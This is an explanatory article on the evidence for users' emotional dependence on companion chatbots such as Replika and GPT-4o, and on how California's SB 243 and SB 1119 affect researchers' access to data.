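The jump is too large and sudden to be seasonal. But these are shares of posts, and upset people post more. Suppose 1,000 people each write one post a month, and 130 of those posts are negative. After an update, 100 of the people each write four extra angry posts. The negative share rises from 13% to 38%, as it did in the Replika data, though only a tenth of the people changed what they wrote.

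De Freitas acknowledges that Reddit users are self-selected and more likely to be heavy users, and that the team studied wording, not clinical assessments. Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University analysed 1,482 posts from the #Keep4o protest and, according to The Decoder, found that users grieved for the chatbot much as people grieve for a dead friend. Lai's group was even more selected, since people who join a campaign to save a chatbot are presumably among those who minded its loss most.

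Comparison with a community that had no update would help separate reactions to the update from the effects of other events. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan et al., 2025) used comparisons of this kind and found that people expressed more grief on Reddit after they started using companion chatbots. Grief in these communities therefore isn't always about an update, though a sharp rise within weeks of one probably is.

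### What distress does and doesn't reveal

These studies record the distress at separation that is part of emotional dependence, in people who might never agree to give up their chatbot for a trial, so they are good evidence that some users had formed strong bonds before the change.

Distressed posts after a chatbot changes are weaker evidence that users needed it. Ruth, for example, might post that she is devastated when her chatbot gets a new personality the week before her exam. Perhaps she can't face the evenings without the old one, or perhaps she had already told the old one which topics she kept getting wrong and now has to explain them again. She may also have paid for a year in advance and feel cheated, as a Replika subscriber might after losing a feature. People can also be sad to lose something they didn't depend on, such as a favourite café.

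A lack of distress can also be misleading. If Ruth moved to a competitor's chatbot that same night and felt fine, she might still depend on having some chatbot to talk to.

How upset people seem also depends on what they think has happened. Poonsiriwong and colleagues studied online communities of companion users and found that reactions varied with whom users saw as responsible, how final they thought the loss was, and how human the companion seemed. OpenAI had reversed its decision on GPT-4o once, so in February 2026 users had reason to think protest might work again, and the number of protest posts may partly reflect that hope.

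Surveying people before a change would make the evidence much stronger. If the people who scored high for dependence in January were the ones who slept badly and missed work in April, we could put more trust in both the questionnaire and the reports of distress. Researchers could also see whether Ruth called her sister more once the old chatbot had gone, and whether she felt better or worse a month later. They can't do this for surprise updates unless a panel study is already under way, but OpenAI announced in January that it would retire GPT-4o for good, which left researchers a couple of weeks to survey users first.

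Even a well-measured reaction would not show what had made people attached. De Freitas says his team can't tell how much of the attachment comes from differences between people, such as having fewer friends offline, though he suspects that the design of the apps contributes too. The effect of the training objective is even harder to isolate, because GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in its abilities as well as its manner, and OpenAI has not published what each model's training rewarded. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says GPT-4o remains available to software developers, so an outside team could offer former users a chat app and randomly assign them GPT-4o or a newer model. That would compare the two models more fairly, but it would not separate the effect of their training objectives from their other differences.

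### Who has the data?

The company knows what users typed, which version they used each day, which tests they were in and what each version was rewarded for in training. Outside researchers can survey people and ask them to share their records, as 326 of Zhao and colleagues' participants did. If Ruth shared her chat history, researchers could see that her evening chats were getting longer, but not whether she had been in a test of a warmer version since February.

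California's first law on companion chatbots does little to help such a study. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), usually called SB 243, requires companies to report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish the data, starting on July 1, 2027. Companies must report how many times they referred users to crisis services in the previous calendar year, how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts, and how they stop the chatbot from discussing them. The reports may include only this information, so they will contain nothing about loneliness, dependence, time spent or training.

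Even the number of referrals will be hard to interpret. A million referrals could come from a million people with one each or 100,000 people with ten each. The number could also double because more users were in distress, the company gained users, or it started detecting warning signs it used to miss.

*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* criticises SB 243 for addressing single conversations rather than changes that build up over months. It proposes that regulators make large platforms publish independent audits of whether heavy emotional use correlates with loneliness and less human contact. These audits would give outsiders far more information than they have now. But a correlation wouldn't show whether heavy use causes either one, so regulators would do better to ask for the results of randomized tests.

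A second law, SB 1119 (Adam's Law), requires audits for child safety and leaves SB 243's reporting duty unchanged. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 10, 2026. According to the National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*, companies that let children use a companion chatbot must have an independent audit by January 1, 2029, or before they first release the chatbot, whichever is later. They must then send a summary to California's Attorney General and publish a less detailed one.

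The June 2026 version of the bill would have had the Attorney General set up a way for qualified researchers to study anonymised, aggregated audit data, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). In April, CalChamber's *Coalition Letter on CA SB 1119* (2026) had raised concerns about sharing audits with researchers and about protecting sensitive business information. The official digest of the final law, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026), mentions no access for researchers. It says the Attorney General can obtain a full audit report for cause and that the report stays confidential.

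SB 1119 may create a natural experiment. From July 2027, companies must limit under-18s to two hours a day with their companion chatbots and turn off notifications, unless a parent changes the settings. They must also take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support or suggesting that the child needs to come back often. Researchers could survey people a few months either side of their eighteenth birthday and compare their dependence on chatbots and contact with friends, without needing a company's logs.

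Turning 18 changes other things too, such as whether someone lives at home, and companies may choose to apply the protections to everyone. The comparison would also test limits on a chatbot's behavior, not on what its training rewards. To study the objective, researchers would still need a company to tell them which version each person used and what that version's training rewarded.
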